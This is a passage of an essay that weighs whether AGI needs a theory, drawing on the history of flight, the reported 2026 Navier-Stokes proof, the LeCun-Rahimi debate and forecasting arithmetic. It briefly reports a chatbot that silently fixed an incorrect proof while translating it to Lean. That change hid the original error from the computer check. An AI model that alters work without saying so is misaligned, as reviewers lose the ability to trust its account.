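Kutta and Joukowski had the right theory by 1906, but many experts did not believe it. The sociologist David Bloor (2011) compares the British and German reactions in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester developed the idea of circulation independently and published it in 1907, but Britain's leading specialists, many of them trained in mathematics at Cambridge, rejected it. They knew that circulation cannot arise in a fluid without viscosity if there was none to begin with, so the theory seemed to assume what it was meant to explain. They thought a proper account would have to start from the equations for a viscous fluid.

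For a time, British researchers preferred Lord Rayleigh's 1876 theory, in which the air breaks away from both edges of a plate and leaves dead air behind it. At small angles, this theory gives only about a quarter of the lift that the circulation theory does. Prandtl's group at Göttingen, which belonged to a tradition of engineering mechanics, was content to use the circulation theory because its results agreed with measurements. Glauert, who worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, studied the German work after the First World War and did much to convert his British colleagues by the mid-1920s.

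Viscosity resolves the British objection. When a wing starts to move, viscosity in the boundary layer causes a vortex to form at the rear edge and drift away. This leaves the wing with an equal circulation in the opposite direction, so the total is still zero. The Göttingen engineers could use the theory without first deriving this process from the Navier-Stokes equations. In Bloor's account, the British reasoned well by the standards of mathematical physics, but those standards kept them from a useful tool for more than a decade. This supports step 3 better than the story of the Wrights does, because here a demand for something close to a fundamental theory held engineers back. But the people who adopted circulation still benefited from having a theory.

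Some people go further and claim that nobody understands lift even now. The science writer Ed Regis made a version of this claim in a 2020 *Scientific American* article, *No One Can Explain Why Planes Stay in the Air*. The complaint is fair when applied to short explanations in plain language. One familiar explanation, that the air above the wing speeds up to rejoin the air below at the rear edge, is wrong because the upper air gets there first. Two others are correct but incomplete. Faster air over the wing has lower pressure, but that doesn't explain why the air is faster. The wing also pushes air downwards and receives an upward push in return, which leaves open how the air above the wing follows its surface. Pressure and motion affect each other, so an explanation that starts with one as the cause of the other will be incomplete.

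Engineers can nonetheless predict the lift of an ordinary wing closely below the stall, and have been able to for about a century. Advocates of the argument from flight therefore cannot cite the difficulty of explaining lift to a passenger as evidence that aeroplane designers still work without a theory.

### The prize problem and OpenAI's claim

The third meaning of "without the theory" concerned a proof, and it became news in 2026. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, one of which is about the Navier-Stokes equations. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Equation* describes two open questions, whether solutions exist and whether they are unique, as the most basic anybody could ask. Jean Leray had proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a weaker, generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts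 smoothly must stay smooth. The alternative is a singularity, or blowup, in which the speed of the fluid grows without limit in a finite time.

The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official statement of the problem, which gives four versions, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that two of them require a proof that smooth flows last forever. The other two, which Fefferman labelled C and D, require an example of a flow that breaks down, and they allow an outside force to push the fluid.

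On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that one of its internal AI systems had proved C and D. OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, states that for any viscosity above zero, there is a smooth force, acting only within a bounded region, that makes the speed of a fluid starting at rest grow without limit in a finite time, while the fluid's total kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit.

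The proof works backwards, choosing the flow and pressure first and then the force. For any incompressible flow and pressure, the force can be set to whatever is left over when the other terms of the equation do not balance, so the equation holds automatically. The hard part is choosing a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth, because the separate terms grow without limit and have to cancel almost perfectly.

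OpenAI's flow has a shrinking vortex at its centre, in which fluid spirals inwards and escapes along the axis. If τ is the time left before the singularity, and h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100, the core changes as follows:

- its radius shrinks like τ^(1/2);
- its height shrinks like τ^(1/2 − h), which is slightly slower, so the core becomes relatively longer and thinner;
- its greatest speeds grow like τ^(−1/2 − h).

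The kinetic energy of the core is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed. The volume scales as the radius squared times the height, or τ^(3/2 − h), and the square of the speed scales as τ^(−1 − 2h). The energy therefore scales as τ^(1/2 − 3h), which falls to zero as the singularity approaches. Each time τ becomes 100 times smaller, the speed grows about tenfold and the energy in the core falls to roughly a tenth. The fluid can therefore reach any speed without unlimited energy.

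This core does not join smoothly to the calmer fluid around it, and in the ring between them the leftover force would become infinite. The proof adds a series of small, rapidly varying pulses in that ring. They take energy from the surrounding flow, grow, and then die away through viscosity. The momentum they carry cancels the part of the force that would have become infinite.

### Who has checked it

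OpenAI released a second version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". According to Hindustan Times, the Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

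In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof and the written paper do not match. One estimate in the written paper bounds the derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the function it starts from. The closest results in the Lean code need five because they rely on a different infinite series. Another estimate, for the effect of pressure, differs in both content and proof.

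Such a mismatch can hide a mistake in the written version. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot silently corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, so the computer check did not reveal the error in the original.

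They argue that the Lean check supports the theorem, but that the written argument still needs ordinary peer review. They do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

OpenAI's result left open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. When Hindustan Times reported the claim later that month, nobody outside their team had checked it. A full check was impossible because they had not released a numerical data file that a key step depends on.

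As of December 2026, OpenAI's result for the forced version has a computer-checked proof but is not yet fully accepted. The claimed result for the unforced version is unverified. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and is generally accepted, so it cannot award the prize for either version before late 2028. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

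The outcome hardly matters for aeroplanes. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, writes that the result does not affect the situations in which engineers use the equations. OpenAI's flow requires a very specially arranged force, and the incompressible equations would stop describing real air as its speed approached that of sound, long before any singularity. If the theorem is correct, engineers have spent decades successfully designing aircraft with equations that do not always have smooth solutions. They never needed the missing proof, so their success without it is not evidence that AI developers can succeed without knowledge they do need.

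## Whether "no theory needed" means "soon"

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Even if researchers don't need a theory of intelligence to build AGI, they could still lack an algorithm, suitable data, enough computing power or a reliable way to tell whether they are making progress.

### How far flight can move a forecast

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI needs a theory which will not come within ten years. If so, AGI cannot arrive in that time. Otherwise, they give it a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. Their overall probability is:

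0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, or 8%

They then read about the Wright brothers and cut the 60% to 30%:

0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14, or 14%

That is a large change for one historical example. But even if they became certain that no missing theory would delay AGI, their total would only reach 20%, because that limit reflects everything else they believe about AI.

The size of the change depends on where a person starts. Someone who saw a 95% chance that the missing theory would block AGI would begin with a forecast of 1%, so cutting the 95% to 30% would multiply their forecast by fourteen. Someone who gave AGI an 80% chance in the absence of that obstacle would go from 32% to 56%. This second person would then think AGI will probably arrive within ten years, but mostly because of the 80% estimate, which needs its own evidence.

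An advocate of short timelines might answer that flight should also raise the 20%, since the Wrights needed only a few years of trial and error. But one successful case is not enough to show how long such trial and error takes.

AI developers might also take longer to build artificial general intelligence without a theory, even if they don't need one. The physicist Adriano Barra told Communications of the ACM that researchers without a theory choose the number of artificial neurons in each layer of a network by guessing and adjusting until the network works. He thinks a theory would save much of the time and electricity this takes.

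Tsvi's 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* criticises what it calls the "no blockers" intuition: the known obstacles to AGI have gone, so it could happen at any time. Tsvi replies that a bridge does not hold weight merely because nothing prevents it from doing so. Somebody has to design it. Tsvi grants that people can make a system perform a task without understanding much about it, and discusses an example from Daniel Kokotajlo, that breeders improve animals while knowing almost nothing of their internal workings. But breeders select among animals that evolution has already made to work, and Tsvi thinks AI developers have no comparable stock of working minds to choose from. (One could object that the human writing used to train AI models is such a stock, at least in part.)

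Tsvi gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and put the median at around 2075, but admitted having almost no idea how much more understanding it would take. The essay is three years old and uses "AGI" in a demanding sense, to mean a system that can affect the world on the scale that humanity does. The objection to the "no blockers" intuition does not depend on those numbers.

Samuel Langley's attempts at flight illustrate the same problem. His full-sized machine of 1903 had an engine more than four times as powerful as the Wrights', so he had dealt with engine power, one of the main obstacles, better than they had. The machine fell into the Potomac River on 7 October and again on 8 December. Langley had scaled it up from models without first testing a piloted glider, and his pilot had never flown.

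### LeCun and Rahimi on alchemy

Some people support step 3 with a broader claim, that working devices usually come before the theory that explains them. The best-known statement of this claim in AI came out of a dispute in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said machine learning had become "alchemy", because researchers relied on methods they barely understood, even though the methods worked well.

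Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, responded the next day, as Synced (2017) reported. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineering artefacts have "almost always" preceded theoretical understanding, and gave five examples:

- the lens and the telescope came before the theory of optics;
- the steam engine came before thermodynamics;
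- the aeroplane came before aerodynamics;
- radio and data communication came before information theory;
- the computer came before computer science.

LeCun's explanation was that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on complicated ones only once they have practical importance. He also thought that demanding theory had already done harm. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because there was no mathematical guarantee that training would succeed, although the networks worked well in practice. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. He also said that criticising the field for its lack of theory was like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later analysed it.

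In several of LeCun's examples, whether the theory or the device came first depends on which theory one picks. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism predicted radio waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in the 1880s while testing it, but Claude Shannon didn't publish information theory until 1948, after radio was in use. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, about a decade before engineers finished the first electronic ones. Aerodynamics had the equations of fluid motion and the lift equation well before 1903, though not a usable theory of the wing. In each case some theory came before the device and some came after, so "almost always" is too strong.

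Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that he and Rahimi wanted better experiments more than they wanted mathematics, so Rahimi was not really asking for the kind of theory that LeCun had in mind. Rahimi and Recht objected to researchers trying things until a benchmark score went up, and thought "because it worked" should be a last resort as a justification. They wanted the controlled experiments that physicists use to explain a complicated system.

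Part of their case was that gradient descent, the standard training method, behaved in ways they could not explain. It adjusts a network in small steps that reduce its error. In some reports, changing only the order in which a computer added numbers led to drastically different results. Researchers also kept altering their networks until gradient descent could train them, so a faster method could do worse on new data because they had selected the networks to suit gradient descent. After the speech, a colleague showed that another example was an ordinary software bug, and Recht conceded this. A program had rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1, which made it divide by zero.

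Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that the alchemical approach was important and sped up research. He thought the main problem was teaching. Experts had built up intuitions from many experiments, but newcomers could not learn them because researchers described whole systems instead of small parts. He and several colleagues later proposed methods such as removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*.

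The Wright brothers had done much the same in their wind tunnel, changing one feature of a model wing at a time. Rahimi was asking for engineering knowledge, and the Wrights' success supports his side as much as LeCun's. Neither Rahimi nor LeCun made a forecast for AGI in this exchange. LeCun's claim is about the order in which devices and theories appear, and even if it always held, it would not let anyone predict how long the devices take. AI researchers were still discussing the comparison seven years later, when *Is this really science?* (Kolter, 2024) offered "a lukewarm defense of alchemy".

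### Volta, Maxwell and the missing theory

Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, compare AI to electricity at some point between 1800, when Alessandro Volta built the first battery, and 1864, when Maxwell presented his theory. In that period people could make useful electrical devices but had no complete theory of them. Poggio and Gabrieli think AI's mixture of intuition and brute force works for now but probably cannot last.

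They propose two principles as the start of a theory. The first, "sparse compositionality", is that the patterns worth learning are built from small parts that each depend on only a few things, which would explain why networks with many layers can learn them. The second, "genericity", is their conjecture that real problems contain useful hints about which way to adjust a network, so simple training methods rarely get stuck.

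The comparison with electricity can support either side, depending on which invention corresponds to AGI. If it is the telegraph, AGI can come before the theory, because telegraph companies were operating by the 1840s, before Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. If it is radio, AGI may have to wait for a theory, because Hertz would have had little reason to look for radio waves without Maxwell's prediction. The first transatlantic telegraph cable is an intermediate case. In 1858 its chief electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, tried to force signals through with a very high voltage, and the cable failed within weeks. William Thomson had already worked out mathematically how a long cable slows and blurs a signal. The company followed Thomson's advice for the cable of 1866, which worked. Whitehouse had relied on practical experience that was adequate for short lines but not for a much longer one.

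Peter Voss, who runs an AI company with a rival approach, argues more directly that AI needs a theory. In *All you need for Intelligence is... What?*, he reviews developers' successive remedies, including larger models, training on human feedback, looking up documents and step-by-step reasoning. He says each added something, but none produced an adaptable general intelligence, because developers were reacting to faults instead of working out what intelligence requires. He wants designs based on human cognition that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. As evidence that a better design exists, he points out that a child learns language from a few million words and runs on about 20 watts.

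A child's efficiency is good evidence that better designs are possible, but weak evidence that an inefficient design cannot work, since a general intelligence could be inefficient and still be general. A series of partial fixes also doesn't show that a theory is missing. The Wrights corrected one fault after another in the same way until 1905. While a search is under way, one that will succeed after a few more corrections can look exactly like one that will never succeed.

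### Theory and practice in other technologies

These cases show how varied the order can be:

| Technology | Practice | Theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Thomas Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Carnot's analysis, 1824; laws of thermodynamics, about 1850 | Practice came first by more than a century |
| Telescope | Dutch spectacle makers, 1608 | Johannes Kepler's theory of lenses, 1611 | Practice came first by three years |
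| Nuclear reactor | Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago, 1942 | Leo Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, 1933; explanation of fission, 1939 | Theory came first |
| Transistor | Bell Laboratories, 1947 | Quantum theory of semiconductors, 1931 | Theory came first |
| Making gold from other metals | Alchemists' attempts, from about 300 to 1700 | Nuclear physics, from 1911 | Practice without the right theory failed; physicists made gold from mercury in 1941 |
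| Fusion power | No power station yet | Hans Bethe's account of fusion in stars, 1939 | Theory has not been enough |

The telescope supports LeCun's point but not step 4. Italian craftsmen were making spectacles by about 1290, and a simple telescope needs only two suitable lenses and a tube. Building one required no theory, yet more than 300 years passed before anyone is known to have done it. Once Kepler had a theory, he almost immediately used it to design a better telescope.

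A nuclear reactor would have been much harder to find by trial and error. Each fission releases neutrons, which may cause further fissions. If every 100 neutrons lead to 99 in the next generation, the reaction dies out, and if they lead to 101, it grows. A builder who didn't know this could stack uranium and graphite below the necessary size, see nothing happen, and have no reason to continue. Fermi's group knew to count the neutrons, so they could learn from about 30 smaller piles before building one that worked. Like the Wrights, they relied on careful measurements, but they needed a theory to know what to measure.

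The alchemists also had theories, but they were wrong. They thought they could change one metal into another with heat and chemicals, which involve about a million times too little energy per atom to alter a nucleus. A failed experiment therefore brought them no closer to gold, and they learned nothing from it about what to try instead. But Live Science reports that Rahimi credits alchemists with advances in metallurgy, medicines, dyes and glass, where a craftsman can see whether a change has improved the product.

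Makers of secret codes had a related difficulty, because an inventor who cannot break a cipher does not know whether anyone else can. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. Trial and error produced the Vigenère cipher in the 16th century, and many people considered it unbreakable for about 300 years, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general method for breaking it in 1863.

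Physicists have known the relevant fusion reactions since before the Second World War, and they can calculate how hot and dense the fuel must be and how long it must stay that way. Keeping it in that state has proved extremely difficult. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from fuel that it heated with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Someone who said in 1939 that fusion power no longer needed a theory would have been largely right, but would have had no grounds for expecting it soon.

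### Counting only the successes

LeCun's examples are all technologies that worked. This biases any estimate based on them of how well people do without a theory, because those who tried and failed left no famous device to include.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose inventors start 100 projects without a theory, of which 9 succeed, and 2 projects with a theory, of which 1 succeeds. Nine of the ten working devices came before their theory, so a historian could truthfully say that devices almost always come first. But a project without a theory had only a 9% chance of success, against 50% for a project with one. A forecast for AGI needs the share of attempts without a theory that succeeded within a given time, whereas LeCun's claim is about the share of successful devices that preceded their theory.

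The table of six technologies cannot provide that figure either. Its cases were chosen to show different outcomes, so the proportions in it don't show how common each outcome is. A fair sample would have to include abandoned projects, most of which are hard to find.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed a version of this problem in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in September 1901, two years before the Wrights flew. He rejected the argument that because people had seen many wonders, nothing was impossible. He pointed out that someone asked in 1800 to imagine the coming century would probably have predicted flying machines but not railways or the telegraph. Most of the 19th century's wonders were not ones people had long sought, so they were weak evidence that a long-sought one would arrive. This reasoning was sound, although his conclusion about flight was badly wrong.

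### How long did flight take?

Even the history of one success gives no clear timescale, because the length depends on the starting date. Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aeroplane in 1799, 104 years before the first powered flight. *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter in a history of NASA's aerodynamic research, starts from his later "triple paper" of 1809–10. If serious work began with Lilienthal's book of 1889, the wait was 14 years, and counting from the Wrights' first glider in 1900 makes it three.

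The choice can alter a forecast a great deal. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. After n years of failure, it puts the chance of success within the next m years at m / (n + m + 1). Someone using it at the end of 1902 to estimate the chance of powered flight within ten years would have got these results:

| Starting point | Years until the first flight | Chance of flight within ten years, estimated at the end of 1902 |
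|---|---|---|
| Cayley's sketch, 1799 | 104 | 9% |
| Lilienthal's book, 1889 | 14 | 42% |
| The Wrights' first glider, 1900 | 3 | 77% |

The last estimate looks best in hindsight, but in 1902 nobody knew that the Wrights' glider was the right place to start counting.

Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the same rule to AGI, which he defined as software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply. Counting from 1956, when the field of AI began, he got a 20% chance by 2036. He rejected this result because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. Using other technologies as a guide, Davidson thought the first-year chance should be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, the chance by 2036 is 9% counting from 1956 and 12% counting from 2000. If progress depends on the amount of research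 done instead of the number of years, the later start raises the estimate from 15% to 25%.

Davidson's correction makes the starting date matter less, but the forecast then depends heavily on the assumed chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1 in 300, his central figure, the 1902 forecaster would have given flight a 2% chance within ten years when counting from Cayley and 3% when counting from the Wrights. In 2021, Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI researchers had come, so the estimate was a starting point to adjust, and AI has changed greatly since then.

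Mapping the history of flight onto AI has the same problem, because the forecast depends on which events are matched, and the history of aviation gives no basis for choosing. If the founding of the field in 1956 corresponds to Cayley's sketch, AGI is due in 2060. If the breakthrough of neural networks in image recognition in 2012 corresponds to Lilienthal's book, it is due in 2026. If the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 corresponds to the Wrights' first glider, AGI should have arrived in 2023.

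### Failed predictions that flight was remote

People who expect AGI soon often point out how badly others misjudged flight. On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first crash, the *New York Times* suggested in an editorial that mathematicians and mechanics might develop a working flying machine in one million to ten million years. The Wrights made their first powered flight 69 days later.

Newcomb argued in a 1901 article that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. He concluded that small machines had an advantage, and he expected the first successful one to carry nothing heavier than an insect. Carrying a man, he thought, would require "some new metal or some new force". But lift also grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can carry its weight by flying about 41% faster, if its engine is powerful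 enough. He also seems to have overlooked Langley's unpiloted steam-powered model, which weighed about 25 pounds and had flown more than half a mile in 1896.

Newcomb thought that experiments on air resistance already allowed engineers to calculate the wing a machine needed, and that the difficulty lay in engines and materials. His mistake was therefore not that he insisted flight needed a fundamental theory of the wing.

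Newcomb was also more careful than his reputation suggests. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* reports finding no original source for his most famous remark, that flight by heavy machines was "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". In an article of 22 October 1903, he wrote that success would have to await a different kind of progress from invention, but he said past experience did not make this conclusion necessary. He thought it quite likely that people would fly between continents in the 20th century.

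Wilbur Wright made the most telling mistake. He later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. That summer's glider had disappointed them, and they had not yet built their wind tunnel. Wilbur knew as much about the problem as almost anyone alive, but the brothers flew in 1903, 48 years earlier than he had predicted.

These failures show that both confident experts and the people building a technology can believe it is remote when it is about to arrive. An AI researcher's sense that AGI must be decades away is therefore weak evidence that it is. But the failures do not show that AGI is near, because people said the same things about flight when it was still remote. If a sceptic had predicted at the start of every year from 1800 to 1903 that nobody would make a powered flight within ten years, the first 94 predictions would have been right and the last ten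 wrong. Quoting only the last few makes scepticism look foolish, just as listing only successful inventions makes trial and error look reliable.

Optimists were wrong about timing too. In 1843 the backers of William Henson's steam-powered aeroplane sought investors for a company that would carry passengers and mail by air, 60 years before the Wrights flew. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

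## Whether one key variable sets the date

One version of the comparison with flight is about timing. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo compares measurements rather than historical events. His comparison rests on a key variable, a measurable quantity that decides when a technology becomes possible. He proposes that for flight it was an engine's power per unit of weight. For AI he thinks it is computing power, and he suggests the human brain's computing power as the level to watch.

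### Shorty and Longs

Kokotajlo imagines two forecasters, Shorty and Longs, who argue about flying machines in the late 1800s and about AI today. The Victorian Shorty says that once engines produce more power for their weight than bird muscle, people should be able to work out the details of a flying machine within a few years. The modern Shorty says that once developers can train a neural network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, they should be a few years from general AI.

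Longs doubts anybody knows what the key variables are. Nobody today knows why brains learn from so much less data than neural networks do, just as nobody in the 1800s could explain how birds soared without flapping or steered without crashing.

Kokotajlo had guessed that flight came soon after engines matched bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio. He then had a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect figures for old engines, and plotted their ratios by year against the ratio for bird muscle. The engines' ratios rose to that level at about the time of the first flights. Kokotajlo concludes that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, though insight and experiment determined who invented it.

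The data have gaps. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the figure for muscle comes from one species of bird. Kokotajlo thinks better data would show much the same thing. He still calls flight weak evidence about AI, because it is a single case.

### How power makes up for a poor design

An aeroplane in level flight has to overcome drag, and the power this takes is:

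horsepower = drag × speed / (550 × propeller efficiency)

Drag is in pounds and speed in feet per second, and 550 converts the result to horsepower. The 1903 Flyer weighed 750 pounds, flew at about 45.5 feet per second and had propellers that were 66% efficient. If its drag was an eighth of its weight, or 94 pounds, it needed:

94 × 45.5 / (550 × 0.66) ≈ 11.8 horsepower

The engine gave about 12 horsepower. A machine of the same weight with twice the drag would need 23.5 horsepower to fly at the same speed, so a stronger engine lets a worse design fly.

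Kokotajlo thinks computing power works in the same way. Developers can use more of it to search for good designs, and a larger network trained for longer can succeed with a cruder design. He claims that this makes a working design easier to find, not that enlarging any design will make it work. For example, an engine a hundred times more powerful would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine fly.

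In his own illustration, Kokotajlo overlooked stability, which extra power does not supply by itself. He suggested that with engines a hundred times better, anyone could fly a U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips and its weight slung low to keep it upright. But the rotors' thrust tilts with the craft, so the low weight does nothing to right it. He added a correction and later wrote in a review of *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that he still endorsed the essay, but that the mistake had made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

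### What a complicated brain shows

Most of the essay attacks a common argument for long timelines: the brain has some important property, evolution took a long time to produce it, nobody knows how to give it to an AI, and so powerful AI must be far off. Kokotajlo replies that brains would have such properties even if a simple network ten times the size could do the same work. He gives several reasons:

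- A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth harder.
- A longer childhood would supply more experience, but also more chances to die before reproducing.
- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it finds clever refinements at little extra cost.
- A blank brain might be very capable and still not pursue survival and reproduction, so much of the brain's complexity may serve to give it the right instincts.

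Kokotajlo says an objection of this kind counts only if its supporter shows that the missing property is probably necessary and that developers probably won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. Soaring fails the first condition because aeroplanes never needed it. Control was necessary, but Kokotajlo thinks it fails the second condition because inventors solved it quickly once they had the engines.

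He tried the test on data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. His best argument was that an AI running a company or an army would have to learn from limited experience, that larger networks use data better but would still fall short of people, and that decades of research had not closed the gap. He thought it was a good argument but had not checked its premises, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued as plausibly about flight control. A reader later pointed to EfficientZero, a 2021 program that exceeded typical human scores on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. That result weakens the claim that the problem would take decades, although learning an Atari game is much easier than learning to run a company.

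Kokotajlo uses "special sauce" to mean whatever AI needs beyond size and training time. Shorty thinks developers can find it within a few years of having the computing power. Longs thinks finding it will take brilliant new ideas, close imitation of the brain or a huge search like evolution's. Kokotajlo considers this the biggest source of uncertainty about AI timelines, and the essay does not settle how much special sauce is necessary.

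### Langley's Aerodrome

If engine power were nearly all that mattered, Samuel Langley should have flown before the Wrights. Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department and made the engine his main concern. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly* recounts that he admired the light engine in a car Stephen Balzer built in 1894. He ordered one for his full-sized machine, the Aerodrome, but Balzer's version gave only 8 horsepower and never ran for more than a few minutes. Langley's assistant Charles Manly rebuilt it with water cooling. According to Google Arts & Culture, it then ran for up to ten hours and weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, the lowest figure in the world until 1906.

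| | Wright Flyer | Langley's Aerodrome |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 12 horsepower | 52.4 horsepower |
| Engine weight | about 180 pounds | about 126 pounds |
| Engine weight per horsepower | 15 pounds | 2.4 pounds |
| Weight of whole machine | 750 pounds | about 850 pounds |
| Machine weight per horsepower | 62 pounds | 16 pounds |

Langley's engine gave about six times as much power for its weight:

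15 / 2.4 ≈ 6.3

The 126-pound weight excludes cooling water and some accessories. With these, each power plant weighed roughly 200 pounds, which reduces Langley's advantage to a factor of about 4.4. The complete Aerodrome had nearly four times as much power per pound as the Flyer. The formula for level flight implies that it could have flown with drag of almost half its weight, given the Flyer's speed and equally good propellers.

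Langley blamed the Aerodrome's failure on its launch from a catapult on the roof of a houseboat. Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* also says the machine caught on the launcher both times. If that was the only fault, the failure shows little about engines or wings.

But the structure was weak too. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which draws on text from the National Air and Space Museum, describes Langley's decision to scale up his small models as a "grave error", because their aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-sized machine. The full-sized wings spanned about 48 feet, roughly three and a half times the span of the models. If every dimension of a machine grows by a factor of s, its weight grows as s³. The bending force at the root of a wing depends on weight times span, so it grows as s⁴. The wing's resistance to bending grows only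 as s³, so the stress in the material grows as s. An exact enlargement of Langley's models would therefore have put about three and a half times as much stress on the wings. On the second attempt, the rear of the Aerodrome collapsed as the machine left the catapult.

Even a clean launch might have ended badly, because the controls were so primitive that Manly would have been "little more than a helpless passenger", according to *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian* in Invention & Technology. The Wrights had spent three years learning to control gliders before they fitted an engine.

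In 1914 the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss tested the Aerodrome without the catapult, fitting it with floats and trying to take off from a lake. The floats raised its weight to 1,170 pounds, and the old engine now gave only about 35 horsepower. At 33 pounds per horsepower, the Aerodrome still had almost twice as much power per pound as the Flyer, but it could not stay up for more than five seconds. Curtiss had a strong reason to make it succeed, because he was fighting the Wrights' patent in court and wanted to show that Langley's machine could have flown first.

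### The deadline and the decade

Langley's failure does not refute Kokotajlo's claim about which decade flight arrived in, because Langley's last attempt came only nine days before the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo also expects insight to determine who succeeds.

The Wrights' schedule is harder to reconcile with the idea that inventors were waiting for engines. In September 1901 Wilbur said that several builders had already made motors weighing 9 pounds per horsepower, much lighter for their power than the brothers' 1903 engine. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, writes that the brothers had identified control as the basic problem and put off the engine until they needed one. They had been working on control since 1899, but started on the engine shortly before Christmas 1902 and ran it in February 1903.

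Hobbs warns against treating the two engines as a contest, because Manly was trying for extraordinary performance while the Wrights wanted an adequate engine quickly and cheaply. By 1902 two bicycle makers with a good local foundry could take two months to build an engine adequate for flight, so engine power was no longer holding them back.

Hiram Maxim had passed the same point earlier. His steam-powered machine of 1894 weighed about 8,000 pounds and had about 360 horsepower. That is 22 pounds per horsepower, or nearly three times the Flyer's power per pound. The machine briefly lifted off its track and broke a guard rail, but Maxim had no good way to control it in free flight. Counting from his machine, the "details" took at least nine years to work out.

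Power could nevertheless replace some skill. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in an ungainly machine with a 50-horsepower engine. European builders had heard about the Wrights' gliders by then, but with about 13 pounds to lift per horsepower, Santos-Dumont did not need wings or propellers nearly as efficient as the Flyer's.

For flight, the key variable showed roughly when success became possible. No inventor could have bought or built a good enough engine in 1850, but some could by the 1890s. From then on, the date depended on how quickly someone solved the other problems. If AI follows the same pattern, a forecaster who knows when developers will have enough computing power still has to estimate how long they will take to find the special sauce.

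### Is intelligence harder to evolve?

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay also objected that flight evolved several times but human-level intelligence only once, which suggests that intelligence is the harder problem. Kokotajlo answered that intelligence is a bundle of abilities, such as memory, imitation, reasoning and learning from little data. Humans may be the only species with the whole bundle, but he thought most of the parts had evolved many times. Dolphins, for example, can learn new games from human trainers in minutes.

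Other readers replied that animals can share an ability because they inherited it from a common ancestor. One argued that the circuits birds and mammals use for learning probably have a single origin. Kokotajlo conceded this was possible but still found it more plausible that efficient learning was not much harder to evolve than flight.

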